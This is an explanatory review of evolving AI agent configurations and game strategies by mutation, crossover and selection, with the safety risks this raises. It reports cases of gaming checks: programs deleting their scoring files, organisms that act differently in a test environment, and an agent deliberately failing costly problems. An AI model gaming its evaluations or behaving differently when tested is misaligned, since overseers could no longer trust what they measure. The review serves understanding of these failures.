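# Evolving AI agent configurations by mutation and crossover, and the safety problems this raises

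## How mutation, crossover and selection work on an agent's settings

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions over several steps, such as reading a request, calling a tool and using the result to decide what to do next. Its configuration is everything a developer can set without retraining the model, from the wording of its prompts to the number of old notes it looks up before answering. Developers mostly tune these settings by hand. In evolutionary search, a program does this instead. It makes many variants of an agent, runs each one on test tasks, and computes a score called the fitness. It then keeps the variants that score well and alters or combines them to make new ones. In terms borrowed from biology, a setting that the search may change is a gene, and an agent's genes together are its genome.

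The same mechanism creates safety problems. Selection depends only on the score, so a variant can win by raising the score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent can also acquire harmful behaviour from its own improvement process without any attacker, which is called misevolution. A search can also produce hundreds of designs in a night, more than anyone is likely to read.

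### What the search can change

*Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) describes an agent's basic loop, in which the agent receives an observation, reasons or plans, acts (often through a tool), gets feedback and moves on to the next step. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds memory to this loop with two functions. Before it reasons, the agent retrieves a context $c_t = \phi(x_t, m_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current observation and $m_t$ is the state of its memory. After it acts, it updates the memory to $m_{t+1} = \psi(m_t, h_t)$, where $h_t$ records what it saw, did and got back.

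The scaffold is the code and prompts around a language model that turn it into an agent. Many 2026 papers call it a "harness" instead. According to *Phronix* (2026), the harness selects which memories enter a limited context window, presents the tools the model may call, executes the calls and enforces permissions. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, counts improvements to the harness as a form of AI self-improvement, alongside a model rewriting its own weights. Because permissions are part of the harness, whoever draws up the list of genes has to decide whether the search may change them.

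Memory genes set the details of $\phi$ and $\psi$: what the agent stores, how fast a stored item loses weight, how many items it retrieves, and how much retrieved text fits in the context. For a sense of scale, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, searched over the settings of a retrieval-augmented generation system, which looks up passages in a document collection before the model answers. The search covered four passage lengths, four amounts of overlap between passages, six values for the number of passages retrieved (from 1 to 50), a weight for keyword matching, two retrieval models, and some choices about rewording the query and re-ranking the results. The listed values give 34,560 combinations, before counting the option of switching parts off, and scoring each combination takes a full test run.

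Behaviour genes, which can look harmless, set an agent's persona, how cautious it is, when it asks a person, and when it stops. In *Evolving Excellence*, Brookes, Voskanyan and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary platform called ARTEMIS to reduce the token use of an agent that solves mathematics problems. The platform rewrote the prompts and set limits on length, and average token use fell by 36.9 percent. Part of the saving came from problems that had used exceptionally many tokens, which the new agent deliberately failed without using any. Accuracy fell from 82 to 78 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Brookes and colleagues suspect the agent would have failed those problems anyway, but the gene that controls when it stops had changed to make it give up on them.

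### One generation

*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) describes a complete genetic algorithm in enough detail to trace one cycle. The variants are small pipelines for writing Python. One language model writes code, a program runs the code against tests, and if the code fails, a second model tries to repair it. The genes are the model in each role, its prompt, its temperature (how random its word choices are), the number of repair stages and the number of attempts per stage.

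The search starts from a population of 20 genomes. Variety matters because crossover can only recombine what the population already contains. *MultiGA* (Ng, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2025) gets variety by drawing its first population from several different language models, though it evolves answers to a question rather than an agent's settings.

The next step is to score each genome on 25 programming problems. Its fitness is the share of problems it solves, minus a penalty of 0.02 for each component in the pipeline to discourage unnecessary components. A three-component pipeline that solves 22 of the 25 problems scores 0.88 − 0.06 = 0.82.

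The program selects parents by tournament. It draws three genomes at random and makes the fittest a parent. A mediocre genome can therefore become a parent if the other two are worse. This is deliberate, because a search that breeds only from the current leader soon has nothing but copies of it. Ng and colleagues instead make their top three candidates parents, pair each with a mate drawn at random from the rest of the population, and drop any candidate that scores under 0.2.

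Crossover then combines the genes of two parents to make a child, and mutation changes some of the child's genes. In McAndrews's program, a child can have several mutations. There is a 25 percent chance of a model swap, a 20 percent chance of a temperature change, and a 4 percent chance of an extra repair stage.

The last step is replacement. The two best genomes pass into the next generation unchanged, a rule known as elitism, and 18 children fill the other places. Elitism would guarantee that the best fitness never falls if scores were exact, but language-model agents' scores are not. In this search, each generation also faced a different set of 25 problems, so an unchanged elite genome could score worse a generation later.

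Some searches also keep an archive of past variants outside the current population, and later generations can draw parents from it. A design that was not selected early on can then return as a parent if it proves useful for reaching better designs. The lineage is the record of which variant descends from which and what changed each time.

A niche is a group of similar variants that compete mainly with one another. McAndrews sorts genomes into three to five niches, using a distance formula that gives the most weight to differences in the number of stages, and divides each genome's fitness by the size of its niche. A genome scoring 0.80 in a niche of eight counts as 0.10, while one scoring 0.60 in a niche of three counts as 0.20. This gives an unusual design some generations to improve before the popular one displaces it.

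With more than one score, there may be no single best variant. Suppose variant A solves 80 percent of tasks at 10 cents each, B solves 70 percent at 4 cents, and C solves 68 percent at 6 cents. B is better than C on both scores, so the search discards C. A solves more tasks than B but costs more, so neither is better on both scores. A and B form the Pareto front, which contains every variant for which no other variant is at least as good on all scores and better on at least one. The second score can be cost, as here, or safety.

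Luck affects the whole process, because with 25 problems one lucky solution adds four percentage points to a genome's score, and the score doesn't separate luck from quality. In one of McAndrews's runs, the winner solved 22 of 25 problems during the search and averaged 93.8 of 164 on the full benchmark over five repeats. Another run's winner solved only 21 of 25 during the search but averaged 98.2 on the full benchmark. A pipeline built by hand through trial and error averaged 94.0, so the evolved designs showed no clear gain over it. Even the 164-problem check is not strictly a held-out test, which would contain only problems never used for selection, because the sets of 25 came from the same benchmark.

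### Two parents and a child

In an invented example, an agent has four genes: temperature, the number of memories it retrieves at each step, a daily decay factor $d$, and a threshold for asking a person. When the agent ranks its memories, one that is $t$ days old gets weight $d^t$. The agent asks a person before acting if its own estimate of how likely the action is to be right falls below the threshold.

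| Gene | Allowed range | Parent A | Parent B | Coin picks | After crossover | After mutation and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.05–1.20 | 0.30 | 1.10 | B | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Memories retrieved | 1–20 | 4 | 12 | B | 12 | 12 |
| Daily decay factor | 0.50–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 | A | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ask below this confidence | 0–1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | B | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Parent A forgets slowly and often asks questions. After a month, a memory's weight is still $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$. Parent B forgets faster, and a memory's weight drops to $0.70^7 \approx 0.08$ within a week. But it retrieves three times as many items as Parent A and rarely asks questions.

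The program flips a coin for each gene to decide which parent it comes from. With four genes, there are 16 possible children, two of which are copies of a parent. This child gets its decay factor from A and the rest from B. The program then picks temperature to mutate and adds a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, the value McAndrews uses. The number drawn is 0.13, which raises the temperature from 1.10 to 1.23. That is over the limit, so the program reduces it to 1.20.

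The allowed ranges used for clamping let a person rule out settings in advance. If the range for the asking threshold began at 0.50, no descendant of these two could have a threshold of 0.40. This would not fully control how often the agent asks, because a persona prompt that led the model to report higher confidence would also make it ask less, even with the threshold inside its range.

### When the gene is a sentence

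Mutation can change a temperature by adding a random number to it, but changing random letters in a prompt produces typos. McAndrews avoids this by having mutation pick from a fixed pool of two or three handwritten prompts for each role. Most other recent systems use a language model to rewrite the prompt.

*FRESCO* (2026) evolves instructions for ranking search results, applying both mutation and crossover to the text of the instructions. To mutate an instruction, a model first diagnoses the ranking errors it led to, then edits it to correct them. Crossover merges two instructions that are strong on different scores. The search returns the whole Pareto front. Crossover is similar in Ng and colleagues' system, where a model receives the task and two parent solutions and writes a child meant to combine their strengths.

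The edits can be specific. In Brookes and colleagues' study, one prompt for an agent that enters programming contests originally told it to "consider edge cases". The evolved version tells it to work out what kind of algorithm the problem calls for and to check named cases, such as an input of size zero. The share of problems on which the agent passed every test rose from 66 to 75 percent, but the p-value was 0.10, so the increase could be noise.

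A language model that has just read the error log makes an educated guess about what to change, so much of the progress may come from the guess. In a classical genetic algorithm, mutation is blind and all progress comes from selection. *Self-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes an extreme case of directed mutation, in which an agent looks for failure patterns in its own records, proposes small changes to its own harness, and keeps a change only after tests confirm that it has not broken what worked before. On held-out tasks in a command-line benchmark, the pass rates of three models rose from 40.5 to 61.9 percent, from 23.8 to 38.1 percent, and from 42.9 to 57.1 percent. The method combines directed mutation with a filter and applies them to a single agent, without crossover.

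Text crossover also makes lineage harder to trace. The record can show exactly which parent supplied a number, such as the value 0.98, but when a model merges two prompts, the child may contain a sentence that neither parent had.

### Genes that depend on each other

The child in the table keeps memories as long as A does and retrieves as many items as B, so it loads twelve items into every step, many of them weeks old. A kept old memories but retrieved only four items, while B retrieved twelve recent ones. Each parent's two settings may have made sense together.

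Whether crossover helps depends on how often genes work only in combination. Crossover works very well if fitness is the sum of each gene's separate contribution. The average child then scores exactly midway between its parents, but the children vary, and the best of the 16 inherits the better version of every gene and scores at least as well as both parents. Selection finds that child or one near it. But if $k$ genes work only as a set, the chance that coin flips take all $k$ from the same parent is $2 \times (1/2)^k$, which is a half for two genes and one in eight for four. Most children of two good parents then come out broken, and mutation alone is safer because it leaves the rest of the genome in place.

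Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, measured how strongly agent settings interact by testing all 32 combinations of five components that can be switched on or off (planning, tool use, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection). On questions that require combining facts from several documents, a small Llama model with only tool use scored 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding step-by-step reasoning lowered the score to 0.217, and adding self-reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. If the two losses added up, an agent with tool use and both of these components would score about 0.145, but it scored 0.271.

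That striking interaction comes from one run. Over ten repeats, the corresponding scores were 0.233, 0.215 and 0.193, which would predict 0.175 for the combination. The combination scored 0.220, so the interaction was in the same direction but about a third as large.

Liu's statistics give only weak support to the idea that developers can judge components one by one. A model that gives each component a fixed effect and ignores interactions accounts for 92 percent of the variance across the 32 agents, and it predicts left-out agents better than a model with interactions does. But tool use alone accounts for about 86 percent of the variance. The tool component included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it scored close to zero, and most of the additive pattern reflects whether an agent could submit an answer. The separate effects of the other four components explain less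 than half of the remaining variance.

One of Liu's arguments for interaction also fails. The paper says that on grade-school mathematics problems, adding components one at a time stops at tool use alone (0.22) and misses the best set (0.43), because adding any other single component to tool use lowers the score. But its table of scores lists tool use plus reflection at 0.33, so a step-by-step search would add reflection, then reasoning, and reach the best set.

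The effect of a setting also depends on the model, which is more worrying in practice because a configuration that a search fitted to one model may be wrong for its successor. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the small Llama model's score but raised the score of a model nearly nine times its size from 0.369 to 0.441 (again in a single run).

The evidence suggests that settings do interact, but moderately, and the results are noisy. *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for searching over whole pipelines. A retrieval method that does well with one re-ranker may do badly with another, so picking the best part at each stage may not produce the best pipeline. A sensible precaution is to let crossover move related genes as a block. In McAndrews's program, a child inherits one parent's whole code writer, including its model, prompt and temperature, and matching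 repair stages are also inherited whole. In the office example with two invented parents, the child would inherit the retrieval count and the decay factor from the same parent.

### Other ways to search

Random search, the simplest alternative to evolution, tries settings at random and keeps the best. Thirty random draws have a 79 percent chance of including at least one configuration from the top 5 percent, regardless of how the genes interact.

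Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to decide which settings to try next, without parents or crossover. One common version, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, fits one probability distribution to the settings that did well and another to those that did badly, then samples settings where the first is high relative to the second. *IRAH* (2026) criticises general-purpose methods like this for not building in the structure of a particular system. Its method searches a tree of structural choices first, then fine-tunes the numerical settings. ARTEMIS, by Brookes and colleagues, evolves single components with a genetic algorithm and uses Bayesian optimisation to combine components that interact.

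Chen and colleagues compared 13 search methods on the same settings, using seven sets of questions and 30 evaluations per search. Six methods, including random search, came first on at least one set, and only greedy search, which always takes the best immediate change, came first on two. The evolutionary method came first on one set and had the second-best average rank, while random search had the fourth-best. The evolutionary method used mutation without crossover, so these results don't show whether crossover helps. On one of the sets, seven of the other 12 methods beat random search in the main comparison, but 11 did in a separate test with 20 evaluations. At budgets this small, the choice of method seems to matter less than the task.

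Kartal and colleagues used a full genetic search, testing about 100 of 46,080 possible pipelines, and found configurations that beat a plain pipeline by 3.8 percent on average. A hundred random draws would very probably have included a pipeline from the top 5 percent, so a comparison with a plain pipeline cannot show how much mutation and crossover contributed.

Gradient training, the method that produces language models, calculates which small change to each of a model's weights would improve the result, then changes all the weights at once. This requires the score to vary smoothly with the weights. An agent's score comes from running tools and tests, and its genes include sentences and yes-or-no choices, so there is no gradient to calculate. Evolutionary search needs only the score, so it works even on models whose weights are secret, and a person can read the settings it produces. But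 evaluation can take a long time. The prompt search for the programming-contest agent took Brookes and colleagues 411 hours. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in *Beneath the Surface* that changing the harness can raise benchmark scores without any change to the weights, but that the improvements are unreliable, costly and inconsistent when moved to other settings.

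## 1987 to 2022: evolving strategies, memory length and internal rewards

Long before language models, researchers evolved much simpler agents, such as tables of responses, short programs and small neural networks. These agents have few enough genes to count, so selection's effects are easier to see. By 2022 this work had shown that selection can change how much an agent remembers and what it learns to pursue. It had also produced many cases of reward hacking.

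### Seventy genes for one game

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. The Axelrod library's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of the documentation for a software collection named after the political scientist Robert Axelrod, gives the standard payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
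|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two players who both defect get only 1 each, less than the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Repeating the game changes the problem because each player can then respond to the other's earlier moves.

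Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a genetic algorithm to search for strategies for the repeated game. He had already held two computer tournaments for it, and tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, had won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A strategy's scores against eight of the second tournament's 62 entries explained 98 percent of the variance in its average score against the whole field, so those eight became the fixed opponents for the evolved strategies.

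An evolved strategy bases each move on the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. The strategy has one gene for each history, which sets the next move to C (cooperate) or D (defect). One gene, for instance, sets the move after three rounds of mutual defection. A game starts with no history, so six more genes specify both players' moves in three imaginary earlier rounds. That makes 70 genes and $2^{70}$, or about $10^{21}$, possible strategies.

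Each run began with 20 random strategies, and every strategy played 151 moves against each of the eight opponents. Strategies with an average score mated once, those one standard deviation above average mated twice, and those one standard deviation below did not mate. Crossover cut both parents' strings at the same place and swapped the ends, so neighbouring genes usually stayed together. Mutation flipped one gene for every two children on average. In 50 generations, a run tested at most 1,000 of the $10^{21}$ possible strategies.

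Axelrod did 40 such runs. In most of them the evolved strategies did about as well as tit for tat, and overall they made the same choice as tit for tat 95 percent of the time. Most of them continued to cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation, defected if the other player suddenly defected, and cooperated again once both players had stopped defecting.

In 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy scored at least 450 points, substantially more than tit for tat's 428. These strategies broke the rule that had worked best for the tournament entries, which was never to defect first. They defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, and used the other player's reaction to tell which kind of opponent they faced. They exploited the one opponent of the eight that could be exploited, and with most of the others they could "apologise" and return to cooperation. Axelrod thought they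 would probably do less well against a different set of opponents. If unsuccessful opponents could also die out, the exploited one would become rare and these strategies would lose their advantage.

He then did 40 more runs without crossover, in which each child had only one parent. Only 5 of them beat tit for tat by the same margin, compared with 11 of the 40 with crossover. This tests crossover directly, which Chen and colleagues' comparison of search methods didn't do. Axelrod reports that the difference is significant at the 0.05 level on a one-tailed chi-squared test, but Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.08. Crossover may well have helped, but 80 runs are too few to be confident.

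Repeating the search also showed how much of an evolved design is accidental. Some three-round histories hardly ever came up, so the genes for them had almost no effect on the score. These genes could still become identical throughout a population because all its members descended from a few ancestors that happened to share them, which biologists call hitch-hiking. This makes an evolved agent hard to trust in situations that the tests never produced, because its behaviour there is whatever it happened to inherit. Even if the whole population behaves the same way in those situations, that is no evidence that the behaviour is good.

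A run could also get stuck because of early choices. Defecting on the first move lowers the score of a strategy that doesn't yet have the genes to use the other player's reaction, so a population that had settled on something like tit for tat rarely found the better strategies. Axelrod discovered them only because he ran the search so many times.

In ten further runs, the strategies played one another instead of the eight fixed opponents. Cooperation typically fell at first, because few of the early strategies responded to what the other player did, and the best reply to an unresponsive player is to defect. After 10 or 20 generations, strategies that returned cooperation began to spread, because they did very well with each other and defectors couldn't exploit them for long. The payoffs stayed the same throughout, but the strategies that scored well changed as the population changed.

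### Letting memory grow

Axelrod fixed memory at three rounds, but Lindgren (1992), in *Evolutionary phenomena in simple dynamics*, let memory length evolve. As Arthur describes the set-up in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, a fixed number of players all play one another, strategies that do well replicate, and those that do badly die. Players occasionally play the wrong move by mistake. Mutations can change a strategy's responses and sometimes lengthen its memory of past moves.

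A strategy that remembers $m$ individual moves needs $2^m$ genes, one for each possible history. The simplest strategies remember only the other player's last move, so they have two genes, the first for the reply to a defection and the second for the reply to a cooperation. If 0 means defect and 1 means cooperate, 00 always defects, 11 always cooperates, and 01 is tit for tat. A strategy with four genes can also remember its own last move.

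Lindgren used three types of mutation. A point mutation flips one gene. A duplication attaches a copy of the genome to itself, so that 01 becomes 0101. The new strategy has memory for one more move, but it behaves exactly as before because the two halves of its genome are the same. The extra memory affects its behavior only after point mutations make the halves differ. A split mutation cuts the genome in half and keeps one half, which shortens the memory.

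The strategy that always defects spreads first, because it exploits strategies that always cooperate. Once those are rare, tit for tat takes over. But tit for tat scores worse when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. Their average falls from 3 points a round to 2.5.

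The four-gene strategy 1001 recovers from mistakes quickly. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. When two players both use 1001, a mistake makes their moves differ, so both defect in the next round and then, because their moves match, cooperate again. But 1001 goes back to cooperating too soon. Against a player who always defects, it cooperates every second round, which gives the defector (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points a round, as much as two cooperators earn from each other. A strategy that defected for two rounds before cooperating again would cut this to (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 2.3. It would have to remember both players' moves in the last two rounds, which takes sixteen genes. Lindgren's populations eventually evolved strategies of this kind, after long stable periods that ended in sudden extinctions. Longer memories spread because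 they helped strategies deal with mistakes and exploiters, though the fitness score gave no points for memory itself.

Part of the growth could still be chance, since a population that starts with the shortest possible memory can at first only evolve a longer one. *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games* addresses this with strategies built from several internal states. Mutations add and remove states equally often, yet the strategies grow more complex, and the paper presents this as evidence that selection favours complexity. The argument is reasonable, but those populations also started with the simplest behaviours, so the results don't entirely rule out chance.

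It is less clear that longer memory leads to more cooperation. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) lets strategies and memory capacity evolve together in public-goods games, where several players decide whether to pay into a common pot. Longer memories evolve more easily when there are few players, and they help sustain cooperation. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, however, argues that if the range of strategies is unlimited, some sequence of mutants can upset any equilibrium, so populations keep moving between high and low levels of cooperation. On this view, how strategies mutate matters more than their reasoning ability.

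Even a short genome can be hard to interpret. *Evolving Personalities in Chaos* (Yildirim, 2025) evolved strategies with 18 genes, two for the opening moves and sixteen for the possible histories of the last two rounds. The environment included random disturbances, such as mistaken moves and lost memories. The paper concludes that such disturbances select for forgiving strategies, but the champion it describes in detail failed to recover from a single accidental defection and defected in 25 of 50 rounds against a player who always cooperated.

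The paper's appendix also decodes a sample genome but wrongly calls it a forgiving variant of tit for tat. The sixteen response genes form four blocks of four. Three blocks are 1001, which means cooperating only after both players made the same move, and the fourth is 0110, the opposite rule. As a remedy, Yildirim proposes having a language model describe each strategy from its results on behavioural tests. Suzuki and Arita (2023), in *An Evolutionary Model of Personality Traits Related to Cooperative Behavior*, instead used short personality descriptions as the genes.

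### High scores nobody wanted

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Several come from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. Its fitness score is the number of tests a repaired program passes. In one case, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order.

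In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, stored in text files. One variant deleted those files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare against and gave every variant a perfect score. This was possible only because the variants had access to the files used to score them.

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. A simulator calculated the forces, and programs scored higher for putting less stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the force was too large a number for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

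A third group wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous. Networks scored well by eating food and avoiding poison, and in every generation the researchers changed which items were safe so that a network couldn't inherit the answers. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory inputs. They succeeded because the researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to remember its last reward and expect the opposite next time, which took far less memory than the task was supposed to need.

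The case most relevant to safety testing comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with small self-copying programs called digital organisms. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them.

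Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, but copying rates kept rising. Organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and they now performed these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and could then copy itself quickly in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

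The test deleted fast copiers that behaved the same way everywhere, so the fast copiers that survived were those that behaved differently in the test. This doesn't require the organisms to have intended to deceive, and any repeated filter can have the same effect if variants can respond to some difference between the test and normal operation.

These stories don't show how often searches go wrong. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes, received 90 and published the best. They do think that a mismatch between the score and its purpose is probably the most common kind of surprise in the field. People are also more likely to notice an exploit that raises scores suddenly or by a lot than one that raises them by an ordinary amount. Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good too soon, and the GenProg researchers looked closely when many perfect programs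 suddenly appeared.

It can also be hard to say what counts as an exploit. One experiment rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. They couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step past the end. But one evolved to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, but a counter fitted to one trail would fail on a longer or shorter one.

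### Copying the better learner

In the 2010s, many researchers built game-playing agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network's weights so that the agent earns more reward. The settings that control training are called hyperparameters, and they include the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020), about a program that plays board games, points out that a developer can often judge a choice of hyperparameters only after long training.

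*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to adjust hyperparameters during training. A population of networks trains in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters, and the program regularly measures each network's performance. In one version of the method, a network in the bottom 20 percent replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a randomly chosen network in the top 20 percent. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 and continues training. The method uses selection and mutation but not crossover, because each copy has only one parent. Unlike in biological evolution, the copy also inherits everything its parent has learned.

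The function that guides training can differ from the score that guides selection. A toy problem in the paper illustrates this. The goal is to maximise

$$Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2),$$

but the learners can't train on $Q$ directly. They train on

$$\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2),$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are hyperparameters, and use $Q$ only to compare results. Two learners start with both $\theta$ values at 0.9. With $h = (1, 0)$, the first learner brings $\theta_0$ down to zero but never changes $\theta_1$, so its $Q$ gets stuck at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The second has $h = (0, 1)$ and gets stuck at the same value for the opposite reason. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes the direction of its training, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement comes from the copying.

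The results on games were strong for the time. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional tasks, the best agent averaged 106 percent of human performance, compared with 93 percent for a random search that used the same number of networks. On six small StarCraft II tasks the gain was modest, from 36 to 39 percent. Agents trained from the start with the population's final hyperparameters did worse than agents whose hyperparameters changed during training, so the changes mattered as well as the final values.

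One of the settings was the unroll length, the number of steps over which training can connect a result with what the agent saw and did earlier. On a maze level where agents had to remember the location of a goal, the unroll length gradually increased across the population. This allowed the agents to learn to use their memory, and they eventually played the level better than humans. As in Lindgren's model, the score did not reward memory directly.

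### Evolving what an agent is rewarded for

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues also let selection change the rewards. Their agents played capture the flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player takes 4,500 actions in a game, so the result gives very little information about which actions were good. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

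The game also awards points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends the opponent back to base. The researchers gave each agent a table $w$ with a reward weight for each of 13 such events. If $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$, reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximise its expected total internal reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\right],$$

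where $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Population-based training then selected among the tables, along with other settings, according to the probability that the agent's team would win. Training therefore taught an agent to pursue the events in its table, and selection kept the tables whose agents won.

From time to time, the program compared two of its 30 agents and estimated from their past games which would win. If the estimated chance of winning was below 70 percent, the losing agent copied the better one's network, reward table and settings. Each copied reward weight then had a 5 percent chance of rising or falling by 20 percent, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

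The evolved agents won more often than the human players in the researchers' tournaments, including on maps that neither had seen before. Agents that used the game's standard points as their reward and trained against copies of themselves levelled off below strong human players. But they differed from the evolved agents in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evolved rewards contributed. The evolved agents also had predictable habits. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional game testers could beat them consistently by studying their preferred routes and avoiding those routes. When the map changed with every game, the testers won only 25 percent of the time.

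The weight on the agents' reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled. About midway through training, the agents began following their teammates, but they later mostly stopped, and towards the end they defended their home base more often. Jaderberg and colleagues link the increase in defence to the larger penalty. That is plausible, but the agents were also becoming more skilled and facing better opponents, which could have had the same effect.

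The agents also changed how they used memory, and by the end they most often recalled memories formed at the entrances to the two bases. They learned this through reinforcement learning, although selection could also adjust the time scale of a slower part of the network that helped them use memory.

An internal reward is the closest thing these agents have to a motive, and here no person chose its final value. A person could read the result, since it was only 13 numbers in a table. But selection acted on those numbers only through their effect on winning, so it would do little to remove an unnecessarily large reward for tagging if the extra tagging lost few games. Like the genes for Axelrod's rare histories, such a reward could spread with a successful lineage and cause trouble only when conditions changed.

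## From 2023: language models rewrite prompts, personalities and norms

Axelrod's and Lindgren's programs changed genes by flipping bits, so a gene had to be simple enough to still work after a random change. In 2023 several groups had a language model make the changes instead. A gene could then be any text that a model can rewrite, such as an instruction, a description of a personality, a rulebook for a group, or a program that computes rewards. But some of what these searches produced comes from the language model's own tendencies rather than from selection.

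### Breeding prompts

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changes only how the classical genetic algorithm makes children. The first population contains both human-written and model-generated prompts. The program scores each prompt on a set of development questions, then chooses parents by roulette-wheel selection, in which a prompt with score $s_i$ is picked with probability $s_i / \sum_j s_j$. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then follows a single instruction to cross two parents and mutate the result. Once there are as many children as there were prompts, the program pools the two groups and keeps the higher-scoring half.

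Most of the selection pressure comes from discarding the worse half of the prompts. Choosing parents by roulette wheel adds little. If all the prompts score between 45 and 50 percent, the best one is only 11 percent more likely than the worst to become a parent. When Guo and colleagues chose parents completely at random instead, accuracy on a sentiment test fell only from 49.9 to 48.7 percent.

Another version imitates differential evolution, a method for lists of numbers that makes a new candidate $y = a + F(b - c)$ from three old ones. Sentences can't be subtracted, so the model finds the parts where two prompts differ, rewrites them, and works them into the best prompt found so far. It then crosses the result with the prompt that the child may replace. The model leaves wording that both prompts share unchanged, on the theory that surviving prompts share what works. When the researchers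 let the model rewrite everything, accuracy on one classification test fell from 75.6 to 69.9 percent.

On seven classification tests with Alpaca, a small open model, handwritten instructions averaged 71.1 percent, EvoPrompt's genetic version 76.3 percent and its differential version 77.1 percent. On 22 harder reasoning tasks, the average gains were 2.5 and 3.5 points respectively, from one run each. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of crossover, because the rival methods also differ from EvoPrompt in other ways.

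EvoPrompt's instruction for making children never changes. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let that instruction evolve as well. Each of the 50 members of their population carries two task prompts, which the model applies one after the other, and a mutation prompt $M$ that says how to rewrite them. With + meaning that one text follows another, the two basic operations are

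$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \text{LLM}(H + M),$$

where $P$ is a task prompt and $H$ is a fixed request to summarise and improve an instruction. The program draws two members, compares their scores on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It picks one of nine mutation operators at random each time. There is also a 10 percent chance of crossover, which replaces a whole task prompt with one from another member, so the program never blends two texts.

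A mutation prompt spreads only if the task prompts it is paired with win their comparisons, because it has no score of its own. This is much like the hitch-hiking genes in Axelrod's runs. Fernando and colleagues found that removing any of the self-modifying operators hurt results in nearly all cases, but the biggest contribution came from having the model redescribe the task when creating the first population, before any selection.

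After 20 to 30 generations, Promptbreeder reached 83.9 percent on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 80.2 percent for a rival prompt optimiser. The winning prompt was the single word "SOLUTION". It is easy to read, but the wording doesn't make clear why it works better than a paragraph of careful advice.

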